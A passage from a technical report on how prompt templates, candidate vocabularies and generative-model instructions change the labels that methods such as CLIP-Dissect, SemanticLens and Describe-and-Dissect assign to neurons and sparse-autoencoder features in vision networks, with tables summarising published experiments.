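| CLIP-Dissect, mean | 0.577 → 0.586 (+0.009) | 0.569 → 0.580 (+0.011) | 0.576 → 0.576 (0.000) |
| SemanticLens, max | 0.464 → 0.523 (+0.059) | 0.423 → 0.480 (+0.057) | 0.500 → 0.537 (+0.037) |
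| SemanticLens, mean | 0.454 → 0.518 (+0.064) | 0.435 → 0.491 (+0.056) | 0.497 → 0.542 (+0.045) |

The template raised the score by an average of 0.053 for SemanticLens and 0.007 for CLIP-Dissect. For SemanticLens, the template mattered about as much as the encoder, since the best and worst encoders differed by 0.051 when used with the template and mean pooling. The pooling method never changed SemanticLens's score by more than 0.012.

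The template also affects how the methods compare. With OpenAI's CLIP and mean pooling, CLIP-Dissect leads SemanticLens by 0.123 when neither uses a template and by 0.068 when both do. INVERT, which relies on annotated images instead of CLIP, averages 0.514 on the same networks and lists. With Mobile-CLIP and mean pooling, SemanticLens scores below INVERT without the template and above it with one. A comparison that gives only one method a template could therefore be misleading.

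The standard errors in the ablation, which range from 0.023 to 0.039, mostly measure how much scores vary across combinations of network and word list. They are therefore weak grounds for doubting even the SemanticLens gains that look small beside them. Dreyer and colleagues also report a benchmark with a separate score for each of the 15 combinations. SemanticLens's scores range from 0.393 to 0.774, and their average is 0.542 with a standard error of 0.029, exactly as in the bottom right cell of the ablation.

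So the standard errors reflect how much harder some combinations are than others. Much of that variation should cancel when the two scores are subtracted, because it is the same with and without the template. The uncertainty of the gain would have to be calculated from the 15 separate differences, which Dreyer and colleagues do not report.

SemanticLens gains a fairly similar amount in all six settings, so the gains are probably not due to chance, although the settings aren't independent because they share neurons, word lists and test pictures. CLIP-Dissect's gains are too small to interpret without the individual differences.

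### Why CLIP-Dissect may react less

Dreyer and colleagues do not explain the difference between the methods. A likely reason is CLIP-Dissect's background term, which lowers the scores of words that fit every unit's images. A template can raise a word's similarity to almost all pictures by about the same amount. In SemanticLens, the whole increase counts in that word's favour. CLIP-Dissect's score depends on the ratio of the word's fit to one unit's images to its average fit over the layer. The template raises both by nearly the same factor, so the score changes little.

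In the example from the start of the report, with three images and three units, suppose a template raises the similarity of "dog" to every image by 0.01 and leaves the other words unchanged.

| Quantity for the first unit | Word | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens: average similarity | "dog" | 0.265 | **0.275** |
| | "animal" | **0.270** | 0.270 |
| CLIP-Dissect: fit before the deduction | "dog" | 0.149 | **0.168** |
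| | "animal" | **0.164** | 0.152 |
| CLIP-Dissect: final score | "dog" | **0.47** | **0.46** |
| | "animal" | −0.08 | −0.10 |

SemanticLens's label changes from "animal" to "dog". CLIP-Dissect's label is "dog" in both cases, and its margin rises only from 0.55 to 0.56, but its label would change too without the deduction.

The deduction in CLIP-Dissect removes only the part of a template's effect on a word that is the same for all units. If the template raises the score for "dog" on close-ups of faces but not on dogs in a landscape, that difference remains in the scores and can still change a label.

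Two tests could check this explanation. If it is right, the simpler WPMI rule should react to templates more than SoftWPMI does, because it makes only 60% of the full deduction. SemanticLens should also become less sensitive to templates if the average image embedding is subtracted from each unit's embedding, which would give it a similar deduction. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) also subtracts the average image embedding when it describes single images as combinations of words, though it does so to reduce the gap between images and texts.

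The background term may not be the whole explanation, because CLIP-Dissect is also less sensitive to other choices. Without a template, changing the encoder moves its score by at most 0.008, compared with 0.077 for SemanticLens. When Bouanani and colleagues increased the number of top images per unit in a ResNet-50 from 30 to 100, SemanticLens's score on a similar test fell by 14% and CLIP-Dissect's by 5%. They attribute the smaller drop to CLIP-Dissect giving less weight to images that activate the unit less, which is unrelated to wording.

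### Which template did the ablation test?

Dreyer and colleagues describe the template in two ways. For the ablation, they give it as "a photograph of a {word}". For the benchmark, they say both methods use the average embedding of four texts: "{word}", "{word}-like", "a {word}" and "an image of a close up of {word}".

The two accounts seem to describe the same labels, so at least one account is probably wrong. The benchmark's 15 scores average 0.542 for SemanticLens and 0.576 for CLIP-Dissect, which match the ablation's values for Mobile-CLIP with the template and mean pooling.

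If the ablation used the four texts, the gain comes from a small prompt ensemble that includes the bare word and can't be attributed to any one template. If it used the single template, the labels and the test pictures both depend on the same phrase, "photograph of a {word}". For an ambiguous word such as "crane", that phrase may lead both the text encoder and the image generator towards the bird, which would give a label chosen with it an advantage in the test. Generating the pictures from several prompts would show how large this advantage is.

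The ablation compares only two conditions, so it measures the gain from one wording but not the spread across several plausible ones. In classification, that spread was often larger than the gain, and some templates did worse than the bare name. The ablation therefore doesn't show that every sensible template will improve SemanticLens's labels. The results are also averaged over the three word lists, so they don't show whether a phrase about photographs helps as much with colours and textures as with objects. The experiment covered only the final feature layers of ImageNet classifiers and did not test SAE features.

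### How many labels changed?

A change in the average score gives only a lower limit on the flip rate, the share of units whose label changes. Because a single label's score can rise by at most 1, the 0.059 rise in SemanticLens's average means that at least 5.9% of its labels changed. For CLIP-Dissect with the same encoder and pooling, the minimum is 1%.

The true figures could be much higher, since some changes make labels worse and others replace a word with a near-synonym. Suppose a template raises the average score of 1,000 neurons by 0.06. The flip rate would be 12% if 120 labels changed and each gained 0.5, but 30% if 180 labels each gained 0.5 and 120 others each lost 0.25. Similarly, the template that Zhang and colleagues tested in classification changed far more answers than its small gain in accuracy suggested.

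No one appears to have published how often labels for neurons, attention heads or SAE features agree across templates, though work on medical or audio networks may include such a comparison. Bouanani and colleagues, whose models include one for skin lesions, use a similar method. They vary the candidate labels, the number of images and the strength of their contrastive subtraction, but they do not compare templates.

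Changing a single feature's name can matter even when the average stays the same. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell land birds from water birds using named SAE features, and kept the five most important features for each class. They sorted these ten features into bird and non-bird concepts by their names, and removed one group or the other. The names included "sparrow", "gull" and "beach", but also "clic". A different name for one feature could have put it in the other group and changed the result.

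Counting the neurons whose names change with the template would take little compute. A new template changes only the text embeddings, so the program can reuse the image embeddings and the neurons' activations. The code that Oikarinen and Weng published for CLIP-Dissect uses a single template, which contains only a placeholder for the word.

The code saves the text embeddings in a file named after the word list and the CLIP model, and loads that file if it already exists. Someone who edits the template and reruns the program in the same folder will therefore get the old embeddings and the same labels, so the flip rate will appear to be zero. Oikarinen and Weng warn about saved files in general and advise deleting them after such changes.

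### Templates in published methods

Most published naming methods encode each word on its own, without a template. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with a plain list of words. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) explain zero-shot classification with the example "A photo of a {class}", but they mention no template when they follow Rao and colleagues in encoding thousands of possible feature names.

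Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, label SAE features of CLIP with SemanticLens's scoring rule. They also use the score to find unexpected features, which contribute strongly to a prediction but match none of the expected labels well enough to pass a threshold. A different template could move a feature's score across this threshold, and so change whether the feature counts as unexpected, even if its best label stays the same.

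The table lists the text that each method encodes, according to its formula, description or code.

| Source | What it describes | Text given to the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect (code) | Neurons | "{word}" |
| *From Colors to Classes* | Neurons of vision transformers | Plain list of words, as in CLIP-Dissect |
| Discover-then-Name (formula) | SAE features of CLIP | "{word}" |
| Joseph and colleagues | SAE features of CLIP | List of names, no template mentioned |
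| SpLiCE (formula) | Single images | One or two words, minus the vocabulary's average embedding |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection (formula) | Neurons and SAE features | The label itself |
| *From What to How* (formula) | SAE features of CLIP | The label, with an empty prompt's score subtracted |
| SemanticLens, benchmark | Neurons | Average of "{word}", "{word}-like", "a {word}" and "an image of a close up of {word}" |
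| SemanticLens, ablation | Neurons | "a photograph of a {word}" |
| SemanticLens, map of connections for "ox" | Neurons | "{word}", "{word}-like" and "an image of {word}" |
| SemanticLens, check of concepts for "ox" | Neurons | "{word}" and "an image of {word}" |

The usual classification template, "a photo of a {word}", is not in the table, and its nearest equivalent is only in the ablation. If the background term does explain CLIP-Dissect's small gains, Discover-then-Name should be more sensitive to templates, because it ranks bare words by cosine similarity without subtracting such a term.

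The last two rows come from the same paper and concern the same class in the same ResNet-50, but the two analyses use different templates and different lists of concepts. If a neuron's label differs between them, a reader can't tell whether the template or the list caused the change.

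## What happens to the names when the candidate vocabulary changes?

The vocabulary is the set of candidate labels, each of which is phrased using the template. A label can be poor because the vocabulary lacks the right word, has words that are too general or too specific, or contains the wrong kind of text for the unit. Researchers have tested vocabularies more often than templates, but few have counted how many labels changed.

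### Units whose true name is known

Oikarinen and Weng ran CLIP-Dissect with five vocabularies on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class. They used the SoftWPMI rule and the ImageNet validation images for all five. Each label's score is again its cosine similarity to the true class name, computed with a text encoder unrelated to CLIP.

| Vocabulary | Average similarity to the true name |
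|---|---|
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

When the candidates were the class names, 95% of the labels were exactly right. The overall average similarity was 0.97, so the wrong 5% must have averaged about 0.5. That is about as close to the correct label as a typical label from the 20,000 common words.

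Part of the jump from 0.53 to 0.97 comes from which names are on the lists. The lists of common words contain only single words, but some class names, such as "sea lion", have more than one, so even a perfect method could not reach 1 with these lists. Scoring the word on each list that is closest to the class name would show how much of the gap comes from the list and how much from poor choices among the available words.

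The same test shows how much the score depends on the other settings.

| What varies | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, all five lists | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Scoring rule, with 20,000 words | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Probing images, with 20,000 words | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Vocabulary, without the class names | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

The vocabulary matters more when it includes the class names than when it doesn't. The last row is more relevant to hidden units, because nobody has a list of their true names. But most of the difference between scoring rules comes from plain cosine, which few people would choose after seeing these results. The other three rules are within 0.04 of each other, so among them the choice of a general word list matters more than the choice of rule.

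CLIP-Dissect scores higher than older methods even without a longer word list. Using Broden's concepts, it scored 0.42 and Network Dissection scored 0.30, though the two used different probing images. MILAN, which has no word list and instead writes a description of the unit's top images, scored 0.28.

The list of class names contains every right answer, and it also has no irrelevant words that could be chosen instead, because each word is the true name of some unit in the layer. Oikarinen and Weng also tested a more mixed list that still contained the right words. They took a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places and used the units for the 267 of its 365 classes whose names appear in Broden. With Broden's concepts and images, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name to 58% of these units, and Network Dissection to 44%.

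CLIP-Dissect chose another word for 42% of the units even though the right one was on the list. The images explain part of this, since using Broden's images instead of ImageNet's on the ResNet-50 lowered accuracy with the class names from 95% to 71%. The list probably contributed too, because Broden mixes scenes with the objects in them, so a word like "bed" can compete with "bedroom".

### Why scores from different lists may not be comparable

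Dreyer and colleagues calculated scores with the ImageNet, Broden and PACO lists on a scale that runs from the worst word on each list to the best, so the scores can't show which list gives the best labels.

Suppose a unit responds to mug handles, with an activation of 9 for pictures of mug handles, 5 for pictures of whole mugs, and 1 for unrelated pictures.

| List | Label | Activation for the label | Lowest on the list | Highest on the list | Score |
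|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | "coffee mug" | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Objects and parts | "mug" | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Objects and parts | "mug handle" | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1.0 |

"Coffee mug" gets a perfect score because the first list contains no better label. "Mug" activates the unit as strongly as "coffee mug" but gets half the score, because the second list contains a better word that the method did not select. "Mug handle" scores no higher than "coffee mug", although it is clearly the better label.

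The rescaling causes no such problem when two methods or two templates use the same list, so it does not affect the template results. Comparing lists requires a scale that stays the same for every list, such as the one Bouanani and colleagues use. They divide the unit's average activation on pictures generated from its label by its highest activation on any of the probing images. The calculation does not include the list's best or worst word.

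### When the right word is missing

Bouanani and colleagues started with the roughly 21,000 class names in ImageNet-21k. They then added candidates that a generative model produced from images that activate the units and similar images that do not. They tested 200 units in each of two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP, a standard one and a "top-K" one, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at a time. The table gives the score described above, in percent, and the number of units whose new label was one of the added candidates.

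| Network | Method | Original list | With added candidates | Units with an added label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 38.9 | 86 |
| | SemanticLens | 28.2 | 34.1 | 77 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP-Dissect | 36.2 | 40.3 | 69 |
| | SemanticLens | 35.3 | 39.8 | 82 |
| Top-K autoencoder | CLIP-Dissect | 53.2 | 57.8 | 67 |
| | SemanticLens | 50.4 | 53.6 | 56 |
| Standard autoencoder | CLIP-Dissect | 33.4 | 33.3 | 56 |
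| | SemanticLens | 29.0 | 30.8 | 74 |

These counts are the closest thing to a published flip rate for vocabularies. For SemanticLens, they equal the flip rate, 28% to 41%, as long as none of the added candidates was already on the list. For CLIP-Dissect, they are a lower limit because labels can also switch between old words, so at least 28% to 43% of its labels changed.

Bouanani and colleagues probably added few labels compared with the size of the list. In an earlier experiment, they generated three candidates per unit. If they did the same here, they added at most 600 labels to about 21,000, or less than 3%. The model wrote the candidates specifically for these units, so 600 random words would have changed far fewer labels. But the result shows that even a very long list can lack good words for many units.

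In ResNet-50, the 86 units with added labels gained 18 points on average, if the other 114 units kept their labels under CLIP-Dissect. A second set of candidates, written without the contrasting images, supplied labels for only 52 units but raised the average score from 31.1% to 36.4%.

When the vocabulary changed, at least 56 of the standard autoencoder's 200 CLIP-Dissect labels changed too, but the average score stayed the same. Either the new labels were roughly as good as the old ones, or the gains and losses cancelled out. A large number of changed labels is therefore not evidence that the original vocabulary was inadequate.

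Better words may also not account for all of the gain. The test generates pictures from the label, and a detailed phrase written from a unit's top images can lead the generator to reproduce more of what those images contain, including parts that do not matter to the unit. Bouanani and colleagues also used real rather than generated images to measure the correlation between a unit's activation and how well the label matches the image according to SigLIP. For CLIP-Dissect, the average correlation over the four networks rose only from 23.7% to 25.1%.

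For one unit in ResNet-101, changing the added candidates seems to have changed the label even though neither label was an added candidate. The unit's top images show green playing surfaces. CLIP-Dissect called it "miniature schnauzer" with one set of added candidates and "koto", a Japanese string instrument, with the other, but neither concept activated the unit. Both labels look like ImageNet-21k names, which were on the list each time.

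Bouanani and colleagues first labelled 64 features of a CLIP-style model for skin images using the shortest list in these experiments, the eight diagnoses in their dataset. After they added generated candidates, 57 of the 64 features got a new label under CLIP-Dissect and 55 under SemanticLens. One of the features responded to hair, which no list of diagnoses would include.

Scores in this test, again based on the correlation with real images, rose from 21.5% to 22.9% for CLIP-Dissect and from 18.3% to 20.0% for SemanticLens. These differences are smaller than the standard errors of about 2.5 points, even though nearly all of the labels changed. A person checking whether the model relies on the lesion or on hair would have learned much more from the second set of labels.

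A user can also make new candidates by combining words already on the list. Oikarinen and Weng tried this by searching over pairs formed from each neuron's 100 best single words. They show two examples and call the results promising, but say the method needs to be faster and more consistent.

### When the words are too general or too specific

A word in the candidate vocabulary may describe a unit correctly but not distinguish it from similar units. Rao and colleagues found pairs of SAE features that shared a name but clearly responded to different things. In one test they added more specific names to the vocabulary, and in the other they removed the shared name.

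| Original name of both features | After adding specific names | After removing the original name |
|---|---|---|
| "bridges" | "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" | "prague" and "lisbon" |
| "tree" | "christmas tree" and "tree in field" | "ornaments" and "branches" |

The added words gave each feature a name that distinguished it from the others. When words were removed, Discover-then-Name chose the remaining word closest in CLIP's space, which was not a broader term such as "structure" or "plant". CLIP associates Prague with a famous arch bridge and Lisbon with a suspension bridge. Someone who saw only the label "prague" would conclude that the feature recognises a city, and could not tell from the label that "bridge" was missing from the vocabulary.

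Rao and colleagues give these cases as examples and don't report how many of the 8,192 features share a name, or how many get a different name when the list changes. They suggest that users can control the level of detail by choosing the vocabulary. This is convenient, but it means a label's level of detail isn't evidence about the unit. A feature for arch bridges will get the general name if the list has only "bridge", and a feature for all bridges may get the specific name if the list has only "arch bridge". Testing the feature on other kinds of bridges would be necessary to find out which name is right.

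When a list contains both general and specific words, the scoring rule determines which becomes the label. CLIP-Dissect's background term favours specific words. If a layer has many dog units, adding breed names to the list could change a unit's label from "dog" to a breed, even if the unit responds to all kinds of dogs.

Bouanani and colleagues compare methods using the ImageNet-21k list, which has names at many levels of detail. For one ResNet-50 unit, their contrastive method chose "thatch palm", a second method chose "palm", and SemanticLens chose "resort area", which describes where such trees often stand. A long list also contains more misleading names. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrastive method at full strength chose "elephant tree", a plant that would not appear in a list of common words. The contrasting images showed other animals, so subtracting them removed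 much of what "elephant" shares with animals. At half strength, the method chose "African elephant".

Adding specific names therefore solves only part of the problem. Sparse CLIP uses 98,619 words, nearly five times the usual 20,000. The larger vocabulary should leave fewer gaps, but it also adds near-synonyms and oddly associated words that could be chosen instead of the correct one.

### Single words or descriptions

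Vocabularies of the same size can contain very different kinds of text. The best-controlled comparison is in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023), which studies attention heads, the parts of a vision transformer that gather information from different places in the image. Each head in CLIP adds a vector to the final image embedding, so researchers can compare its output with text.

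Their method, TextSpan, describes each head with a set of texts instead of a single label. It works in four steps.

1. Collect the head's output vectors for many images, and the embeddings of all candidate texts.
2. For each text, compute its inner product with every output vector, and choose the text for which these values vary most.
3. Remove the direction of the chosen text from the head's outputs and from the remaining candidates.
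4. Repeat until the set has the desired size.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the texts by keeping only the part of each head's output that the chosen texts can express, then measuring CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They compared 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT with the 3,498 most common English words. The descriptions gave higher accuracy for every set size from 10 to 60 texts per head. With 60 descriptions per head, accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the unmodified model. Both sets had the same number of candidates, so the advantage must come from the kind of text.

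A third pool had 28,767 descriptions written for the ImageNet classes. This larger, better-matched pool gave higher accuracy than the general descriptions when each head had only a few texts, and about the same accuracy with 60. The choice of pool may therefore matter even more for a single label, although the experiment did not test fewer than ten texts per head.

This accuracy measures how much information the chosen texts preserve as a group, not whether each text correctly describes what the head does.

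The pool also affects how clear a head's role appears. After seeing ChatGPT's first descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues asked it for more examples of certain patterns, including colours and letters. The top five texts for one head all have the form "A photo with the letter V", each with a different letter. The head may well specialise in letters, but this would have been less obvious if the pool had contained only one sentence about letters.

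Other heads seemed to have no clear role, and Gandelsman and colleagues suggest a gap in the pool as one possible reason. Such a gap can matter in practice. They used the texts to find heads that respond to locations, then removed those heads' contributions to stop CLIP from judging birds by their background. For the larger of two common CLIP models, accuracy on the most difficult combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing random heads raised it to 57.7% at best. Without place names and scenes in the pool, it would have been much harder to tell which heads to remove.

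### The same neurons described from two lists

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, applied a similar idea to single neurons. Most of a neuron's effect on CLIP's output passes through later attention layers, and they found that a single direction in CLIP's space describes this effect well. They approximated each direction $r$ by a weighted sum of a few text embeddings,

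$$r\approx\sum_{j}\gamma_j\,t_j,$$

where only $m$ of the weights $\gamma_j$ are not zero. The texts came from lists of 10,000 or 30,000 common words, or from about 28,000 image descriptions. With few texts per neuron, the descriptions preserved CLIP's accuracy better, but the gap disappeared as $m$ rose towards 128. Single words can evidently make up for their limits in combination, which is no help to a method that keeps only one.

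Gandelsman and colleagues also print the top texts from both kinds of list for eight neurons. The table shows the first two texts with a positive weight for three of these neurons.

| Neuron | From the image descriptions | From 30,000 common words |
|---|---|---|
| 2137 | "Photo with a lime garnish", "Image with candies in glass containers" | "refreshments", "gelatin" |
| 2914 | "Photo that features a stretch limousine", "Image capturing a suit with pinstripes" | "motorhome", "yacht" |
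| 1517 | "Chair with a foot pedal control", "Image with graffiti on a train" | "bus", "wheelchairs" |

The themes overlap, but the first texts would make quite different labels. The clearest case is neuron 1517, for which both lists produce one text about a chair and one about a vehicle, but in opposite order. A method that kept only the first text would name the neuron after a chair with one list and after a bus with the other. Many of these neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the list can determine which one becomes the label. For another of the eight examples, the two lists agree well, with "Picture with falling snowflakes" from one and "snowy" from the other. Eight examples are too few to estimate how often the choice of list changes what a neuron is named after.

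### Lists that score alike

Bhalla and colleagues checked how much SpLiCE, which describes single images as combinations of words, depends on its vocabulary. They built their main vocabulary from the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION, a large collection of web images. They then removed many near-synonyms by dropping entries whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another entry.

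For the check, they built a second list the same way from the captions of MSCOCO, a much smaller collection of everyday photographs. They replaced each CIFAR-100 image's embedding with SpLiCE's combination of words, then measured zero-shot accuracy and cosine similarity to the original embedding. The 10,000 most common words from each source gave almost identical results on both measures. With 5,000 words from either source, accuracy was lower but cosine similarity was unchanged.

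The two lists may still describe the images with different words. Bhalla and colleagues did not compare them, and different combinations of words can add up to similar vectors. They note that "lemon" can stand for "yellow" and "fruit", so if only one list contained "lemon", the two lists could reconstruct a picture about equally well but describe it differently.

The unchanged cosine similarity is especially weak evidence, because in another test their vocabulary often did no better on this measure than random vectors. Accuracy, by contrast, fell clearly when they used a list of concepts that a language model had generated for earlier work, and it rose on ImageNet when they added the class names, many of which are animal species that are hard to describe in one or two words.

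The source of a list also determines which associations can appear in it. One of the most common words in SpLiCE's descriptions of face powder was "benefit", the name of a cosmetics brand. The word helps predict web captions, but a reader who doesn't know the brand would misunderstand it. If a method for naming units used the same list, it could label a cosmetics feature "benefit".

### Counting concepts by layer

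Some studies use labels to describe whole layers or networks. *From Colors to Classes* used CLIP-Dissect to compare the layers of vision transformers. It found mostly colours and textures in early layers and more objects and animals in later ones. The number of different concepts also increased with depth, and fine-tuning a network for a particular task generally reduced that number.

Counts like these depend on how many words the list has for each kind of concept. Suppose a list has 30 words for colours and 3,000 for objects and animals. A layer with 300 units that respond to 300 different shades can have at most 30 different labels, while a later layer with 300 object units could have 300. The number of concepts would appear to rise tenfold, although the units in both layers are equally varied. English has far fewer common words for colours and textures than for things, so any ordinary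 list will have some of this bias.

The shift from colour labels to object labels in deeper layers is more robust to a change of vocabulary than the number of concepts is. If every layer uses the same list, the list alone cannot make the share of colour labels fall with depth, so the units must also differ between layers. But the size of the shift depends on the list, because a unit that responds to a colour can get the name of an object.

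Oikarinen and Weng show several such cases. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect labelled at least four units "snorkeling". For two of these, MILAN's descriptions mention fluorescent blue and green objects. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. Human annotators made the same mistake with the second unit. The list of 20,000 common words surely includes "blue" and "stripes", so missing words didn't cause these errors. Someone counting units by category would record "zebra" as an animal and "snorkeling" as an activity. If the list contained only colours and textures, they would count all of these units as detectors of simple patterns.

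The number of units that get a label also depends on the list. Dreyer and colleagues suggest comparing two networks by how many of their units receive a label from a given list. If the list suits one network's training images better than the other's, that network will seem to have learned more. Under SemanticLens's rule, adding words never lowers a unit's best score, so with a fixed threshold it never reduces the number of labelled units. It can, however, raise or lower the number of different labels. For example, if two units are labelled "sparrow" and "gull" and the new word "bird" scores higher for both, they end up with the same label.

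Oikarinen and Weng estimate how many neurons are interpretable by setting a threshold at the lowest SoftWPMI score above which human ratings of the labels averaged at least 0.75 out of 1. By this standard, 70% of the neurons in a ResNet-18 and 78% in a ResNet-50 were interpretable, and they conclude that roughly 20% to 30% have no simple explanation. But the labels came from the list of single words, so some of the remaining neurons may have a simple explanation that takes two or three words, like the ones Bouanani and colleagues added. Labels below the threshold still had an average rating of 0.53, so many were at least partly right.

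To test how much of a trend comes from the list, a researcher could randomly remove words until it has equal numbers of words for colours, textures, objects and animals, label every layer again, and repeat this with several random selections. If the number of different concepts still rises with depth, an excess of object words can't be the reason.

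## Do descriptions written by a generative model avoid the problem?

A generative model can write a label from a unit's top images without a template or a candidate vocabulary, so the right word cannot be missing from a list. But the user still has to choose the images, the model and the instruction, and each choice can change the label. Researchers have measured the effect of the images fairly well but have hardly measured the effect of the instruction's wording.

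### From a trained captioner to general-purpose models

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, by its own account the first method to write free descriptions of single units. MILAN learned from people. According to *DeViL* (2023), its training data contain more than 50,000 human descriptions of neurons. Annotators saw the 15 images that activated a neuron most, with everything masked except the regions where the neuron responded. For a new unit with masked top images $E$, MILAN looks for the description $d$ that maximises

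$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d).$$

According to *CoSy* (2024), an image captioning model estimates the first term, and a small language model trained on the same human descriptions estimates the second. The second term penalises sentences that would suit almost any neuron, much like the background term in CLIP-Dissect, but unlike that term it does not depend on a word list or on the other units in the layer.

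MILAN still has a kind of vocabulary, because it learned to write only as its annotators did. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) describe MILAN as brittle outside its training data. Their three-step method, Describe-and-Dissect, replaces the specially trained captioner with general-purpose models.

1. Crop the regions that activate the neuron most and add them to the probing images, so that both details and whole scenes can appear among the top images.
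2. Have a captioning model, BLIP, describe each top image, and have GPT-3.5 Turbo write five candidate labels that summarise what most of the captions share.
3. Have Stable Diffusion draw ten pictures of each candidate, and choose the label mainly by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron.

On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave Describe-and-Dissect labels for hidden layers of a ResNet-50 an average of 4.15, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect and 3.21 for MILAN. They picked the Describe-and-Dissect label as the best of four about half the time. However, they saw only the images that most activated each neuron, so they could not tell whether a label named something that the images shared but that had no effect on the neuron's activation.

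The advantage of free description is less clear in the final layer, where the correct names are known. The average similarity to the true class name was 0.46 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.28 for MILAN. CLIP-Dissect, choosing from 20,000 common words, reached 0.53 on what appears to be the same measure, though with slightly different probing images. Free description therefore seems to help most with hidden units, which often have no one-word name.

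### The instruction takes over from the template

In Describe-and-Dissect, GPT-3.5 receives captions and an instruction, but not the pictures themselves. Bai and colleagues call a precise prompt "crucial to the method's overall performance". They instruct GPT-3.5 to write a label of one to five words that covers most, but not necessarily all, of the similarities between the captions. The prompt includes two worked examples, one of which has the answer "red-themed scenes".

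The published labels for a ResNet-50 include "blue-themed oceanic scenes", "green-themed imagery", "dark-themed imagery" and "yellow-themed flora and patterns". Few people would describe pictures this way, so the model probably copied the form of the example it was given. Running the method again with different examples would show whether it did. If the example is the cause, it affects labels more visibly than a CLIP template does, because it shapes the text that people read.

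Instructions also set how general a label will be, as the vocabulary does in CLIP-based methods. One instruction for describing units of language models forbids quoting any word from the example texts and calls for "overarching concepts", so a unit that responds to one particular word will tend to get too broad a label. An instruction for image features calls for the main concept rather than small details, which is unhelpful if the feature responds to a small detail.

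Letting a model write descriptions freely does not guarantee varied labels either. When Bai and colleagues labelled a layer of a satellite image classifier, 42% of the neurons got labels about fishing. Removing all of these neurons did not change the accuracy for any of the ten classes, so they probably respond very little to satellite images. The probing images also included photographs from ImageNet and Broden, and the fishing labels may describe those.

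### Which images the model sees

Multimodal language models accept images as well as text, so they don't need the separate captioning step. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice and arrangement of images affect the labels such models write. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of image networks for computer-generated faces, microscope images of tumour tissue, and satellite images. GPT-4.1 wrote labels for all three, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, also wrote labels for the faces.

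GPT-4.1 received each label with up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature, and judged which images showed the concept. The label's score is the F1 of these answers, which falls both when GPT-4.1 picks images that don't activate the feature and when it misses images that do. Random guessing scores 50%. The table shows the difference in points between the best and worst option for each choice.

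| What varies | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example images, from 1 to 24 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Layout of the images | 3.8 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Which activating images | 5.7 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Which non-activating images, if any | 8.6 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

More examples helped on every dataset, but most of the gain came from the first eight. With a single example, the labels for faces scored 48.2%, no better than guessing.

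The images that activate a feature most were often a poor choice for labelling, even though nearly all labelling methods rely on them. Using only the most extreme images gave 63.6% for tissue and 65.0% for satellite images, while choosing at random from roughly the upper half of the activating images gave 69.9% and 71.2%. Meissen and colleagues explain this with the example of a feature for weakly stained tissue, which may respond most strongly to empty slides. Extreme images did little harm with the faces, probably because computer-generated pictures contain few such oddities.

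The best layout also depended on the dataset. Showing activating and non-activating images in two grids worked best for faces, while showing every image separately worked best for tissue and satellite images. But the instruction changed along with the layout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of layout from that of wording. The instruction for separate images refers to a concept present "on the left" and missing "on the right", although the images are not side by side. Meissen and colleagues did not test different wordings with the same images and layout.

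They estimate that differences above 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on the dataset, are statistically significant. They based this estimate on repeating the evaluation with new test images, so it does not include the variation that would come from regenerating the labels with a new random sample of examples.

Average scores also hide large changes for individual features. Two methods of choosing non-activating images gave averages of 65.9% and 67.2% over 512 face features. At least one method produced a label that scored above 75% for 230 features, but both did so for only 116. The choice of method therefore determined whether the other 114 had a good label by this standard, although some may have been close to the threshold. The study does not report how many labels changed in meaning.

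Some labels can be wrong even when the average score is good. In a test with 14 known facial attributes, the generated labels averaged 85.2% and the true names 88.2%. Yet the label for red lipstick was "Dark/Black Lipstick", and the label for dark hair was "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Meissen and colleagues show that a wrong label can score well if its concept usually occurs with the true one. If a feature detects the true concept with an F1 score of 0.9, and the two concepts accompany each other 90% of the time, the wrong label would score about $0.9\times0.9=0.81$.

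### What the images are compared with

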